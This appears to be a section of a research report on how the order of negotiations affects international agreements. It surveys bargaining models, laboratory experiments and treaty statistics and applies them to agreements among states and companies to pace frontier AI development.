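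A sequence can also fail because the first partner doesn't trust the leader. Suppose B would benefit from a three-way deal but lose from a deal with A alone. A promises that C will join later, but once B has signed, A may be satisfied with the two-party deal and stop there. B expects this and refuses to go first. A can solve the problem by promising to compensate B if C never joins, or by binding itself to make C an acceptable offer. A middle power that restrains its own developers on the understanding that Washington will follow is in B's position, and would want one of these guarantees in writing.

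### Building blocks, stumbling blocks and dominoes

Aghion and colleagues were responding to a debate that the economist Jagdish Bhagwati began in the early 1990s, when he asked whether trade deals among a few countries are "building blocs" on the way to worldwide free trade or "stumbling blocs" that prevent it. He leaned towards "stumbling blocs", because members that already have privileged access to each other's markets may lose interest in liberalising further. The economist Lawrence Summers replied that some liberalisation is better than none and that a few large blocs would find it easier to negotiate than many separate countries.

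The model can produce either result once governments care more about their producers than about the country as a whole. In one example, free trade among all three countries would raise total profits, and they would agree to it if partial deals were banned and they had to bargain together. But a deal between the leader and one follower raises profits even more, so the leader makes that deal and stops negotiating.

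In the opposite example, the leader's producers would lose more from free trade than the other two countries' producers would gain, so talks among all three fail. But a deal with one follower lowers the price of the other's exports, which makes the country left out willing to accept worse terms than before. The leader can then bring it in, and free trade follows. This kind of building block works only by hurting the last country. Aghion and colleagues find that it can't occur when both followers would gain from being left out, as they would in most environmental agreements and in the example of slower training runs.

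Richard Baldwin's domino theory, from the 1990s, describes how a bloc can grow without a leader planning the sequence. When some countries integrate their markets, exporters in other countries lose business to rivals inside the bloc and press their governments to join. Each new member makes the bloc's market larger and exclusion more costly, which may lead the next country to join.

Suppose two founders form a bloc, each member imposes a penalty of 1 on every outsider, and four other countries would lose 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 7 by joining. The first outsider faces a penalty of 2 and joins. This raises the penalty to 3, so the second joins, which raises it to 4, so the third joins. The fourth faces a penalty of 5 and stays out. If the second country would have lost 3.5 instead, the process would have stopped after one accession. A domino effect can therefore extend an agreement to many countries,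 but a large gap between one country's loss and the next can stop it, and a country that would lose a lot by joining may never join. If the most powerful country trades least with the members, it could well be the one that stays out.

The domino theory also applies only if exclusion hurts outsiders. In an agreement on restraint, outsiders benefit from each new member's restraint without restraining themselves, so the pressure on them to join falls as the group grows.

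### Climate talks in stages

*Multilateral versus sequential negotiations over climate change* (Caparrós and Pereau, 2017) shows that a leading country may choose to build its coalition in stages even in a model where outsiders gain from every emissions cut that members make. The country's choice depends on how much each country would get by free riding and on whether the game is convex, which roughly means that a newcomer adds more to a coalition the larger the coalition already is. Except in a few cases, all countries eventually join.

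The example of ten developers from the last section shows how staged payments can help. The stable group has four members, and a fifth developer would lose 0.7 by joining. But its restraint would be worth 0.3 to each of the four, or 1.2 in all, so they could pay it 0.7 and still gain. A sixth developer would also need 0.7, and its restraint would be worth 1.5 to the five existing members. If members can't leave once they have joined, the group can keep paying developers to join until it includes all ten.

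However, every developer would rather join late. A founder in the group of four earns 0.2, while an outsider earns 1.2 and can expect an offer later, so each of the first four may wait for someone else to begin. A small group could also hardly afford to pay a much larger company to show restraint. The result that everyone eventually joins is less comforting for AI than for the climate if the delay lasts several generations of AI models.

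An earlier version of the paper, Caparrós and Péreau (2015), adds an agency that tries to facilitate the talks. In this model, the agency has an incentive to speed up bargaining within each stage but lengthen the interval between stages, which presumably makes the gradual route less attractive to the leader. An organisation that hosts AI talks might therefore do more good by making partial agreements slow to extend than by offering a rapid series of them, although an abstract model gives only limited support for this conclusion.

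### Admitting the keenest states first

So far, C has only chosen whether to join, but its joining may also change what the agreement requires. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) study admission standards and the order and speed in which a group admits new states. They argue that a group can keep an agreement deep by starting with the states that most want to cooperate and admitting the others later.

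A small example shows why the order might matter. Five states must share a single standard. Their ideal levels are 10, 9, 6, 5 and 3, where 0 means no standard, and each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal. If all five begin together and vote by majority, they choose 6. If the three that want the highest standards begin alone, they choose 9. The state that wants 5 then joins, because 9 is closer to its ideal than 0 is, but the state that wants 3 stays out.

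The members might persuade the last state to join by offering it something else, such as access to their markets. But three of the five states would then prefer a lower standard and could reduce it by majority vote to 6, the same level as if all five had started together. If a change required four of the five votes, the standard would stay at 9. Starting with a small group therefore keeps the standard higher only if the founders make it hard to lower before they admit the others.

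*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* calls this later weakening a trade-off between deepening and widening, since it can appear as a group expands even if the group faced no such choice at the start. Gilligan's objection still applies, because the trade-off arises only if every member must accept the same standard. A political difficulty also arises when the last state to join is the most powerful. It would be accepting rules that others had designed to stop it from changing them, and it might prefer to found a rival group.

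### When the initiator needs every signature

If a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, an agreement is of little use until every important party has signed. Economists have studied a similar problem in land purchases. Suppose a buyer needs two adjacent plots for a project worth 1, and neither plot is worth anything alone. If the buyer pays 0.4 for the first, the owner of the second can demand nearly 1, since the 0.4 is already spent. A buyer who foresees this loss of almost 0.4 won't buy the first plot.

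*Information Acquisition and Strategic Sequencing in Bilateral Trading* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2015) considers a buyer negotiating for two plots of land that may or may not be useful alone. A buyer that knows the plots' values tends to start with the more valuable one, because it can then refuse an excessive price for the other. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement should start with the pair of parties whose deal would be worth having even if nobody else joined. For an agreement on the pace of AI development, the United States and China are more likely to be such a pair than two middle powers are.

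The order also reveals information. An owner whom the buyer approaches first can guess that its plot is valuable and charge more. Krasteva and Yildirim find that a buyer does better by committing to not knowing the plots' values when the plots are only moderately dependent on each other, but benefits from knowing them when the dependence is strong.

Noe and Wang (2004), in *Fooling All of the People Some of the Time*, suggest that a buyer of highly complementary goods can gain by approaching the sellers in a random order and keeping that order confidential. A seller that knows it is last can ask for nearly all of the project's value. One that might be first has to be more careful, because a high price could make the buyer abandon the project at the start. The buyer needs to create less uncertainty about the order when the sellers have more combined bargaining power.

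Companies could keep their talks secret more easily than governments, whose talks journalists and intelligence services watch closely. But secrecy conflicts with the strategy in the first case, where C joins because it has seen A and B ally, so an initiator cannot conceal an early deal from later parties and also use it to pressure them.

Chen and Zápal (2019), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, reach a related result about a leader who buys votes to pass a policy. The leader should begin with the most opposed of the members whose votes it seeks. If the leader pays up front, it must fully compensate the first members it approaches because they are indispensable, while later members are dispensable and get almost nothing. However, a vote passes with a fixed number of supporters and binds the losers. An AI agreement would not bind states or companies outside it, so the most powerful party never becomes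 dispensable.

### What it means to be strong

*Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) models a leader who negotiates with two parties that differ only in bargaining strength, meaning how likely each is to make the final offer. The total gain is largest if the leader begins with the stronger bargainer.

The first deal affects how much the second can achieve, but the leader, A, values the second deal only in proportion to what it expects to keep. If the second party, C, makes the final offer 80% of the time, A expects to keep only 20% of the gain from their deal, so it gives that gain little weight when it writes the first contract with B. If C makes the final offer 30% of the time, A expects to keep 70% and gives the gain much more weight. The terms that A and a weak B write for themselves may therefore suit a strong C badly, even if A intends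 from the start to bring C in.

But the order that is best for everyone may not be best for the leader. If each party suffers from the other's agreement, the leader also prefers to start with the stronger one. If each benefits from the other's agreement, the leader often does better by starting with the weaker one, taking a larger share of a smaller total. Negotiating with both at once can also suit the leader in this case. Münster and Reisinger point out that starting with the weaker party here matches later advice from Lax and Sebenius to get the easy parties on board first when parties benefit from each other's agreements.

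This appears to contradict the second case, in which C benefited from the first deal and A lost C by starting with B. But C could enjoy that benefit without signing. In the main version of Münster and Reisinger's model, a party that doesn't sign gets the same payoff whatever the others do, so nobody can free ride. Their advice to start with the weaker party therefore fits an agreement to share safety research among members better than an agreement on restraint.

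### Which order suits which agreement

Starting with the weaker or more willing parties makes sense when their deal would hurt the stronger party if it stayed out, and when they can sustain the deal until it joins and resist its attempts to split them. A requirement that models pass safety tests before sale could meet these conditions if the founders' markets were large enough. But if the founders had no good substitutes for C's models, C could threaten to withhold them.

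Negotiators should approach the stronger party first if it would gain from staying out while others restrain themselves, as long as it believes that its refusal would prevent that restraint. They should also approach it first if an agreement with it alone would be valuable, or if the terms would have to be rewritten to suit it. The drawback is that the stronger party can demand large concessions, because everyone knows the others are waiting for its answer.

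Bringing everyone together is best when every party would gain from being left out and a single refusal would actually end the talks. These conditions might hold with five frontier developers, but with 193 states, someone will probably refuse and the rest will probably continue without it, so the threat of ending the talks would no longer deter refusals.

A and B can sometimes avoid choosing between these orders, because obligations need not begin in the order in which the parties negotiate. They could draft a pacing agreement, sign it on the condition that C also signs, and change nothing in their laboratories until it does. C would then have no restraint to exploit while it decided. If C would race ahead of them if they slowed down alone, it would also have little reason to doubt that they would hold to the condition. They would still have to leave C enough room to amend the text, and all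 three would remain unrestrained until C made its decision.

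## Laboratory experiments on growing groups and moving first

The parties in formal models work out their payoffs correctly and expect everyone else to do the same. Experimental economists test how closely real people match this behavior by paying them to play simple games. Starting with a few players has helped groups in coordination games, where each player wants to make an effort if the others do. In games where players can free ride, the results are mixed and often discouraging.

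### Groups that depend on their weakest member

In the minimum-effort game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number anyone picks. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) used a version in which each player earns 20 cents more for each step up in the lowest number and 10 cents less for each step up in their own. Each player earns 90 cents if everybody picks 7 and 30 cents if everybody picks 1, but a player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents.

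A player gains nothing by cheating here, because if the others all pick 7, the best reply is also 7. The only reason to pick less is doubt about the others, and that doubt grows with the size of the group. Suppose each of the others will pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 then pays better than picking 1 only if the chance that all of them pick 7 is more than a half. A player with one partner only needs to think that the partner will probably pick 7, but a player with eleven has to be about 94% sure of each one.

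*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reported the first experiments with this game and found a large effect of group size. Twelve of the 14 fixed pairs reached 7, but in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, at least one person picked 1 in every round after the third. In the later experiments that Weber surveyed, 18% of three-person groups were unanimous at 7 by the fifth round, while 37% had at least one person choosing 1. At least one person chose 1 in 80% of six-person groups and in every group of eight or more.

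Large organisations nevertheless manage to coordinate, and Weber suspected that they could because most of them began small. He tested the idea on groups of 12 students. Each group started with two players. A third joined after five or six rounds, and after two to four more rounds the rest began joining, about one a round, until all 12 were playing in round 18 or 19. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the room and saw the lowest number from every round. In three others, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing what had happened. Five further groups had all 12 players from the start.

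| Treatment | Lowest choice in the first round with twelve players | Lowest choice in the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Grown, newcomers knew the history (9 groups) | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grown, newcomers did not (3 groups) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Twelve from the start (5 groups) | 4 or less | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers were still at 7 when the last player joined. Three others had already collapsed, and a fourth collapsed soon afterwards. Weber used three slightly different schedules, and each produced at least one failure, so slow growth is not a reliable method. But even the groups that failed stayed above 1 until they had at least nine members, which no earlier group of that size had done.

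The groups whose newcomers didn't know the history fared worst. All three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members, and in each, at least six of the ten newcomers first chose a number below 7. The sample is small, though. When Weber counted each group as a single observation, the advantage of growing with a known history was only weakly significant (p of about 0.1 against the groups that started with twelve members, and 0.07 against those with uninformed newcomers).

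In one of the failures, the players seem to have noticed that the lowest number dropped by one whenever somebody joined, and several began to lower their own choices in anticipation. Members of an agreement that is weakened a little at each accession could start to do the same. Weber also describes a companion experiment in which one person, the manager, decided when to add players. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and the lowest choice fell. Two of them started again, went more slowly, and built groups of twelve that coordinated at 6 and 7. He suggests that waiting for signs that a group is ready may be better than following a fixed timetable.

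Weber's newcomers had only been waiting to join, but a company or state that joins an AI agreement may have spent years racing the founders. He acknowledges that his results don't show how to fix a large group that already coordinates badly. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* comes closer to addressing this problem. Players could leave their groups or merge them, and larger groups had economies of scale. Some players formed small groups that chose maximum effort, and they learned not to panic when effort dipped. Players who had doubted these groups at first were eventually persuaded, and most communities ended up with large, efficient groups. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel obtained maximum effort even with 24 players by letting each player choose whom to exclude as a partner.

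In that last experiment, players could protect themselves from a bad partner by refusing to deal with it, but excluding an outsider from an AI agreement would not protect the members from a catastrophe caused by the outsider's models.

### Moving first when others can free ride

Economists usually study free riding with a public goods game. Each player keeps some tokens and puts the rest into a shared account that benefits everyone. Each token contributed is worth more to the group than it costs, but at some point contributing another costs the giver more than they get back.

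In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had 192 students play such a game in pairs, for 15 rounds with changing partners. Each player had 17 tokens a round, and one member of each pair benefited more from the shared account. Extra tokens were worth less as the account filled, so a selfish player would give less if the partner had already given a lot.

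When both members of a pair chose at the same time, they gave an average of 14.3 tokens between them. When the player who valued the account less went first, the pair gave 13.3, which was not significantly different. When the player who valued it more went first, the total fell to 10.2. Theory predicts an even bigger fall, to 6, because the player who values the account more would normally give most of the tokens, but by moving first can give nothing and leave the partner to give the smaller amount that the partner wants. In AI diplomacy, the equivalent would be the state most worried about the risks announcing early that it will not slow down, in the hope that the others will have to.

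The tactic didn't work in the laboratory. The players who valued the account more earned an average of 1,203 points when they went first, compared with 1,289 when both players chose at the same time. Second movers were also willing to lose money to punish a partner who contributed little. When the player who valued the account less went first, the other player gave less than the amount that would have earned them the most in 49% of games. About two-thirds of the punishments in these sequential games followed an opening contribution of two tokens or fewer.

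In another version, one player got so little from the account that the order of moves should have made no difference. The order did not affect the total contributed, but it did affect who contributed.

| | Average points when moving first | Average points when moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Player who valued the account more | 1,164 | 1,321 |
| Player who valued it less | 1,219 | 1,373 |

Both players did better by going second. When the player who cared more opened with a large contribution, the partner usually gave little or nothing. Gächter and colleagues attribute their results to second movers being ready to punish free riders but reluctant to reward generosity. This is discouraging for a first group that hopes to win over latecomers by setting a good example, particularly if the founders are known to care more about the risk.

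Other experiments found more benefit from moving first. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Levati, Werner Güth and others (2007) report that groups gave more when one member contributed before the rest, and more still when that leader could exclude people from the group. Whether one person always led or members took turns made no significant difference. But when groups had to install a leader themselves, only a minority managed it, even though groups with leaders did much better. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, pooled experiments of this kind and found that a leader raised contributions persistently, with a larger effect in larger groups. However, Yu and Kocher (2020) list several studies in which the effect was weak or not significant.

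The disagreement with Gächter and colleagues probably comes from the payoffs. In the standard public goods game, a token is worth the same however many others are in the account. Selfish followers give nothing whatever the leader does, so the leader's gift can't reduce their contributions, and it may encourage followers who like to match what others do. In the Nottingham game, the leader's gift made the follower's own tokens less valuable. AI developers may be in an even worse position than the Nottingham students, because one company's restraint can make it more profitable for another to speed up.

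Moving in sequence can also help when a benefit depends on contributions reaching a threshold. In *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, two players had to reach a set total, and they succeeded significantly more often when one went first. Second movers often punished partners who had given less than half of the total. But a first mover who gives half removes the other's fear of contributing for nothing. Two developers whose joint restraint was enough to avert a disaster might also benefit from moving in sequence, if each could see what the other had done.

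### Voting on a deal that leaves someone out

Players in these games could not make binding agreements. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) added that option. Groups of four students in Amsterdam played 20 rounds together, with 20 points each per round. They first said whether they were willing to commit all their points to the shared account. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on the agreement, which took effect only if all of them approved it. Anyone who had not volunteered could still give nothing.

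In one version, each point in the account paid 0.4 to every player. With no agreement and no contributions, each player kept 20. If three players formed an agreement, each member earned about 23.3 after a small running cost, and the outsider earned 44 if they contributed nothing. If all four joined, each earned 31.5.

The leave-or-join test from the cartel literature selects the agreement of three, because it is the smallest in which each member earns more than if nobody contributed. But when three students volunteered, they approved their agreement in only 23% of cases. When all four volunteered, they approved it in 69% of cases, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. In a second version, where each point paid 0.65 and two members were enough to benefit, the approval rates were 38% for two volunteers, 37% for three and 91% for four.

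The chance to form agreements more than doubled average contributions in the first version, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the second, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, but the difference was not significant.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unfairness, since the outsider earned almost twice as much as the members. The rejections may also have been partly strategic, because the same four people played together repeatedly and a refusal in one round might bring in the fourth player in the next. Either way, the students often rejected deals that would have benefited them, because somebody had stayed out. A threat to do so is hard to believe in models of rational bargaining, but it may be more credible in practice, which helps anyone drafting a conditional commitment.

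It seems to work best in very small groups. Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), repeated the experiment with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the payoffs so that an agreement covering a given share of the group was equally profitable at every group size.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
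| Rounds in which a binding agreement formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposed agreements for which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval rate when everyone volunteered | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Approval rate when at least three-quarters volunteered, but not everyone | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

About a fifth of the players always voted against an agreement that covered most of the group but left somebody out. These players were no more common in large groups, but 90% of the groups of twelve had at least one, compared with 42% of the groups of four, and one was enough to block the deal. Rejection also put less pressure on outsiders in larger groups. After a vote failed in this way, an outsider volunteered in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four, but only 28% in the larger groups.

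A handful of frontier developers is close in size to the groups that did fairly well, while even a summit of twenty states is larger than the groups that nearly always failed. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty for large groups, because the laboratory rules gave every volunteer a veto. Real states can go ahead without a state that objects, though this leaves one more party outside the agreement.

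In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition whose rules made its members act fully in their common interest, as theory predicts. A coalition can instead let its members choose a lower minimum contribution, but Detemple and Kosfeld cite a 2014 study by Dannenberg and others, using groups of ten, in which this did no better than requiring full contributions. A shallow first agreement may therefore fail to attract the wide membership that would justify it.

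### Students and states

The sums were small. Students in Gächter's experiment earned an average of £12.69 for about 75 minutes, and those in Kosfeld's earned €23.90 for two hours. A dislike of unfairness that costs a student three points might not hold when billions of dollars are at stake. But politicians do talk in similar terms. Kosfeld and colleagues quote Australia's environment minister, who said as the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 that he did not think the protocol could succeed without the Americans.

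Diplomats can also talk, whereas Weber's players had to guess one another's intentions and Detemple and Kosfeld banned all communication. Talking would presumably help, though Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate. But diplomats have fewer chances to learn from failure. Kosfeld's groups needed many rounds to become good at reaching full agreement, and a failed AI summit might take a year to repeat.

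The experimenters also took care of two hard problems, verification and enforcement. Weber announced the true lowest number after every round, and in the agreement games the members' contributions were automatic once they had voted. No institution can yet do either for AI developers. All the players in both sets of experiments also had the same choices and payoffs, so the last to join was never stronger than the founders. A newcomer in Weber's game could ruin the result for everyone by choosing a low number, but had no greater strength with which to demand better terms.

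### Trust or temptation

One can tell which kind of game a developer is in by asking what it would do if it were certain that all its rivals would hold back. If it would hold back too, its problem is trust, as in the minimum-effort game. If it would take the lead instead, its problem is free riding, which reassurance about its rivals will not solve.

A developer that expects a single reckless project to end in catastrophe faces the trust dilemma described in the models of the AI race, while one that thinks the danger is remote mainly sees a chance to win customers. Both kinds may take part in the same negotiations, each unsure how the other sees the danger. A first group made up of the most worried companies could therefore coordinate well for a while and then fail when it admitted a sceptic.

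An agreement to slow down is probably closer to a free-riding problem at present, because defecting brings an immediate commercial reward and the danger is disputed. Common formats for reporting accidents are closer to a coordination problem, since each company loses little by using them and gains more when the others do too. A small group could reasonably start with these formats and expand.

Penalties for defecting could turn pacing into the kind of coordination game that Barrett and Dannenberg describe, and Weber's method would then be relevant too. The founders would need to comply for a while before expanding, admit newcomers slowly, and give each newcomer evidence of compliance that it could check itself. The delay could be a drawback in a fast-moving field. Weber's pairs practised for five or six rounds before anyone joined them, and if a round corresponds to one generation of AI models,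 that much practice might take a year or more.

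## Statistical studies of treaty negotiations

Researchers have also collected data on hundreds of real treaties, mostly on trade and the environment, to see whether talks with fewer parties finish sooner and whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. But nobody assigns states to small and large groups at random, as experimenters can with people.

### How long trade talks take

*Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) begins with the rounds of world trade talks held under the GATT and then the World Trade Organization (WTO).

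| Round | Began | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | over 123, still unfinished in 2012 |

Larger rounds generally took longer, but the Torquay round had more participants than either of the next two and took less than half as long. The later rounds also covered harder subjects, such as services and patents. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of participants from that of the agenda.

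Moser and Rose therefore studied 88 regional trade deals from 1988 to 2009, which took an average of 28 months to negotiate. They estimated how likely talks still in progress were to conclude at any given time. Doubling the number of members reduced that chance by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 46%. Talks between countries in different regions were about half as likely to conclude at any given time as talks within one region. In a simpler comparison, talks between two parties were 2.8 times as likely to conclude in any given period as talks among more.

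The result weakened when Moser and Rose also controlled for whether the United States, the EU or another trade bloc took part. The estimated effect of the number of signatories shrank by about a fifth and its margin of error almost tripled, so it was no longer statistically significant. Deals with many signatories presumably tend to involve a bloc, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

*Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) found a smaller effect in 198 trade negotiations since 1990. Each extra member lengthened the talks by about 2.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 3.8%, so going from two members to ten would add about 19%. On Moser and Rose's estimate, the same change would make talks nearly three times as long, if the chance of a deal were the same every month. Part of the gap may arise because Lechner and Wüthrich controlled for how much each deal demanded and how strictly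 it could be enforced. Their largest agreement also had 91 members, and a few very large groups can strongly influence an average effect per member.

They measured depth by counting how many of 152 possible provisions went beyond anything a country had accepted in its previous trade deals. Democracies generally finished sooner than autocracies, but the advantage disappeared once a deal required new commitments on about 19% of the provisions. Mölders (2015), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, studied 107 deals and also found that deeper ones took longer to negotiate and ratify, and that two-party talks were faster than talks with more parties.

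A small group can be very slow if it attempts a lot. India and Sri Lanka signed a trade deal after 26 days of talks, while Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years to agree on one of the most demanding deals in the data.

Lechner and Wüthrich also found that talks took about 18% less time when a major market, such as the United States or the EU, was negotiating with weaker countries. The estimate is only weakly significant. It may mean that weaker countries hurry to gain access to a large market, which would favour a first group that has such a market to offer. We can infer little from it about a group of weaker countries that hopes to bring in a stronger one later.

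There is less evidence outside trade. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, built a dataset of 170 agreements on various subjects, recording how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, then analysed the length of talks for 168 agreements. She tested the number of parties, but emphasises that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. If governments treat AI as a security matter, this is a weak reason not to ask the UN for the first proposal. But states may turn to such organisations for security problems they cannot settle alone, in which case the talks would have been slow anyway.

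### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

Some formal models predict that an agreement must become shallower to attract more parties. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) looked for this trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, adjusted for how long it had been open, and compared treaties with and without various features. The intervals in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

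| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |

Treaties with numerical targets had fewer ratifications, as the trade-off predicts, although the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. Bernauer and colleagues found no significant effect of monitoring or enforcement and concluded that negotiators need not always weaken a treaty to attract members. But the uncertainty intervals are wide enough to include a loss of a fifth of the ratifications. The researchers also concede that many of these provisions may be nominal, and a government has no reason to avoid an inspection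 that will never happen. An agreement to inspect data centres would be a much harder test of their conclusion.

The estimated effect of assistance is so large that money probably doesn't explain all of it. Negotiators tend to offer help to developing countries when they need many of them to join, and such treaties would have drawn wide membership anyway. The analysis also counts every ratification equally, so a treaty that thirty small states join scores higher than one that China joins. Bernauer and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis for the richest and most populous countries, and their main results held.

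Using a different method, two members of the same team, Spilker and Koubi (2016), found that "hard" treaties did deter ratification. They examined whether each of 162 countries ratified each of 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Countries were also less likely to ratify if their constitutions required a legislative supermajority. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so a first group that hopes to add the United States later may do better with an agreement that the president can accept without the Senate, though the next president could abandon it as easily.

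### Clauses that affect latecomers

A treaty's founders can make joining easy or hard. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that took no part in the talks can accede only if the treaty allows it or the parties agree. By default, the convention also requires every negotiating state to consent before the treaty enters into force. Nearly all multilateral treaties replace this default with a minimum participation clause, which sets their own threshold. The effects of these clauses are hard to evaluate because few treaties lack one. A more useful study would compare high thresholds with low ones, or clauses that name particular states with clauses that require only a certain number.

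Clauses that let members leave are also pervasive, according to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005). In a random sample of treaties registered with the UN, Barbara Koremenos found that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause and the typical one expires after a set period (*(Re)discovering the continent*, 2016). More than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. About half of all agreements included a way to settle disputes, and just over half included some form of monitoring.

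Giving the agreement an end date may help a first group start quickly. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. They attribute this to parties bargaining harder over terms that will bind them for longer. A short agreement would also give latecomers a chance to negotiate changes when it expired, but it would offer less security to founders who had slowed down because they expected others to join.

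Notice periods matter for the same reason. A founder may want to leave quickly if a rival outside the group pulls ahead, but also wants plenty of warning before another founder leaves. Notice rules vary widely among treaties. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while the Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for the first three years and then required a year's notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes four months' notice for an AI treaty, which is shorter than the notice in roughly seven out of ten of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

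*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) used data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014. It found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, although there were few such agreements. States were also more likely to sign if they had accepted the same type of withdrawal clause before. Founders could therefore copy an exit clause from treaties that the states they hope will join later have already joined.

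These studies provide little evidence on how often agreements that began with a few parties later grew. The GATT is the obvious success, growing from 23 participants in its first round to 153 in the Doha round. It did not clearly weaken as it grew. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* notes that the WTO, which began with around 100 members, was presumably deeper than the GATT. In the model from *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a small coalition can expand over time if its members cooperate only partially, but broad, shallow agreements tend to be short-lived.

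But the GATT is famous partly because it grew, and we can't learn from such successes how many small agreements stayed small. Gilligan and Simonelli recorded how many states negotiated each agreement, while Bernauer and colleagues recorded how many eventually ratified. Combining the two kinds of data would give a rough measure of growth. Researchers would still have to separate out the many agreements whose founders didn't want more members, such as those on a shared river.

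### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose that the number of parties has no effect on how long talks take. There are 50 easy problems, which take one year to settle, and 50 hard ones, which take four. Governments prefer to handle easy problems in small groups, so they send 40 easy problems and 10 hard ones to small groups and the rest to large ones. The small groups take an average of 1.6 years and the large groups 3.4. An observer who compared the two would conclude that small groups work about twice as fast, although group size had no effect.

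The bias can also make small groups look slower than they are. Naím recommended small groups because universal talks had failed. If governments follow this advice, small groups will receive the problems that look hopeless. In the example, sending 40 hard problems and 10 easy ones to the small groups would make them look half as fast as the large ones.

Failed talks distort the comparison further because they leave no treaty to count. If all 40 hard negotiations in large groups in the first case collapse, the only large-group treaties left are the 10 easy ones, which took one year each. Large groups then look faster than small ones, even though four-fifths of their negotiations failed. This is a serious problem for the studies above because Moser and Rose included only signed deals, and Bernauer and colleagues included only completed treaties.

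Lechner and Wüthrich found direct evidence of selection in trade negotiations. They compared pairs of countries that began talks with pairs that did not, and countries with similar records of past deals were more likely to begin. They then adjusted their estimates of the length of talks to account for this. Such an adjustment can deal with differences that researchers can measure, such as trade records or distance, but is much less useful for trust between leaders or a private belief that a deal is achievable.

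The content of an agreement also depends on who negotiates it. Negotiators who want many members may weaken the targets before anyone signs, which leaves fewer demanding treaties for countries to reject. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they have probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter countries from ratifying. To correct for this, they would need to find, for each of the eight treaty features they studied, an outside influence that affects ratification only through that feature, which they consider impossible. Withdrawal clauses raise a similar difficulty. Koremenos argues that states fit a treaty's design to the problem, and she and Nau found longer notice periods where the temptation to cheat was greater. Comparing long notice periods with short ones therefore partly means comparing different problems.

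### A more informative comparison

The ideal study would take many similar problems and choose at random whether a few parties negotiated each one first or everyone negotiated it together. Governments won't agree to this, but something unrelated to the difficulty of a problem may occasionally decide the format. For example, an organisation's chair might rotate on a fixed schedule between countries that favour small drafting groups and countries that favour open sessions. Researchers could then compare the issues that came up under each kind of chair. They would need to include every attempt, successful or not, and follow it long enough to see who joined later and whether the members complied.

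They would also need many cases. If half of all talks succeeded when everyone started together and 70% succeeded when a few parties went first, a study would need about 93 negotiations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five of each, the expected result would be three or four successes against two or three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

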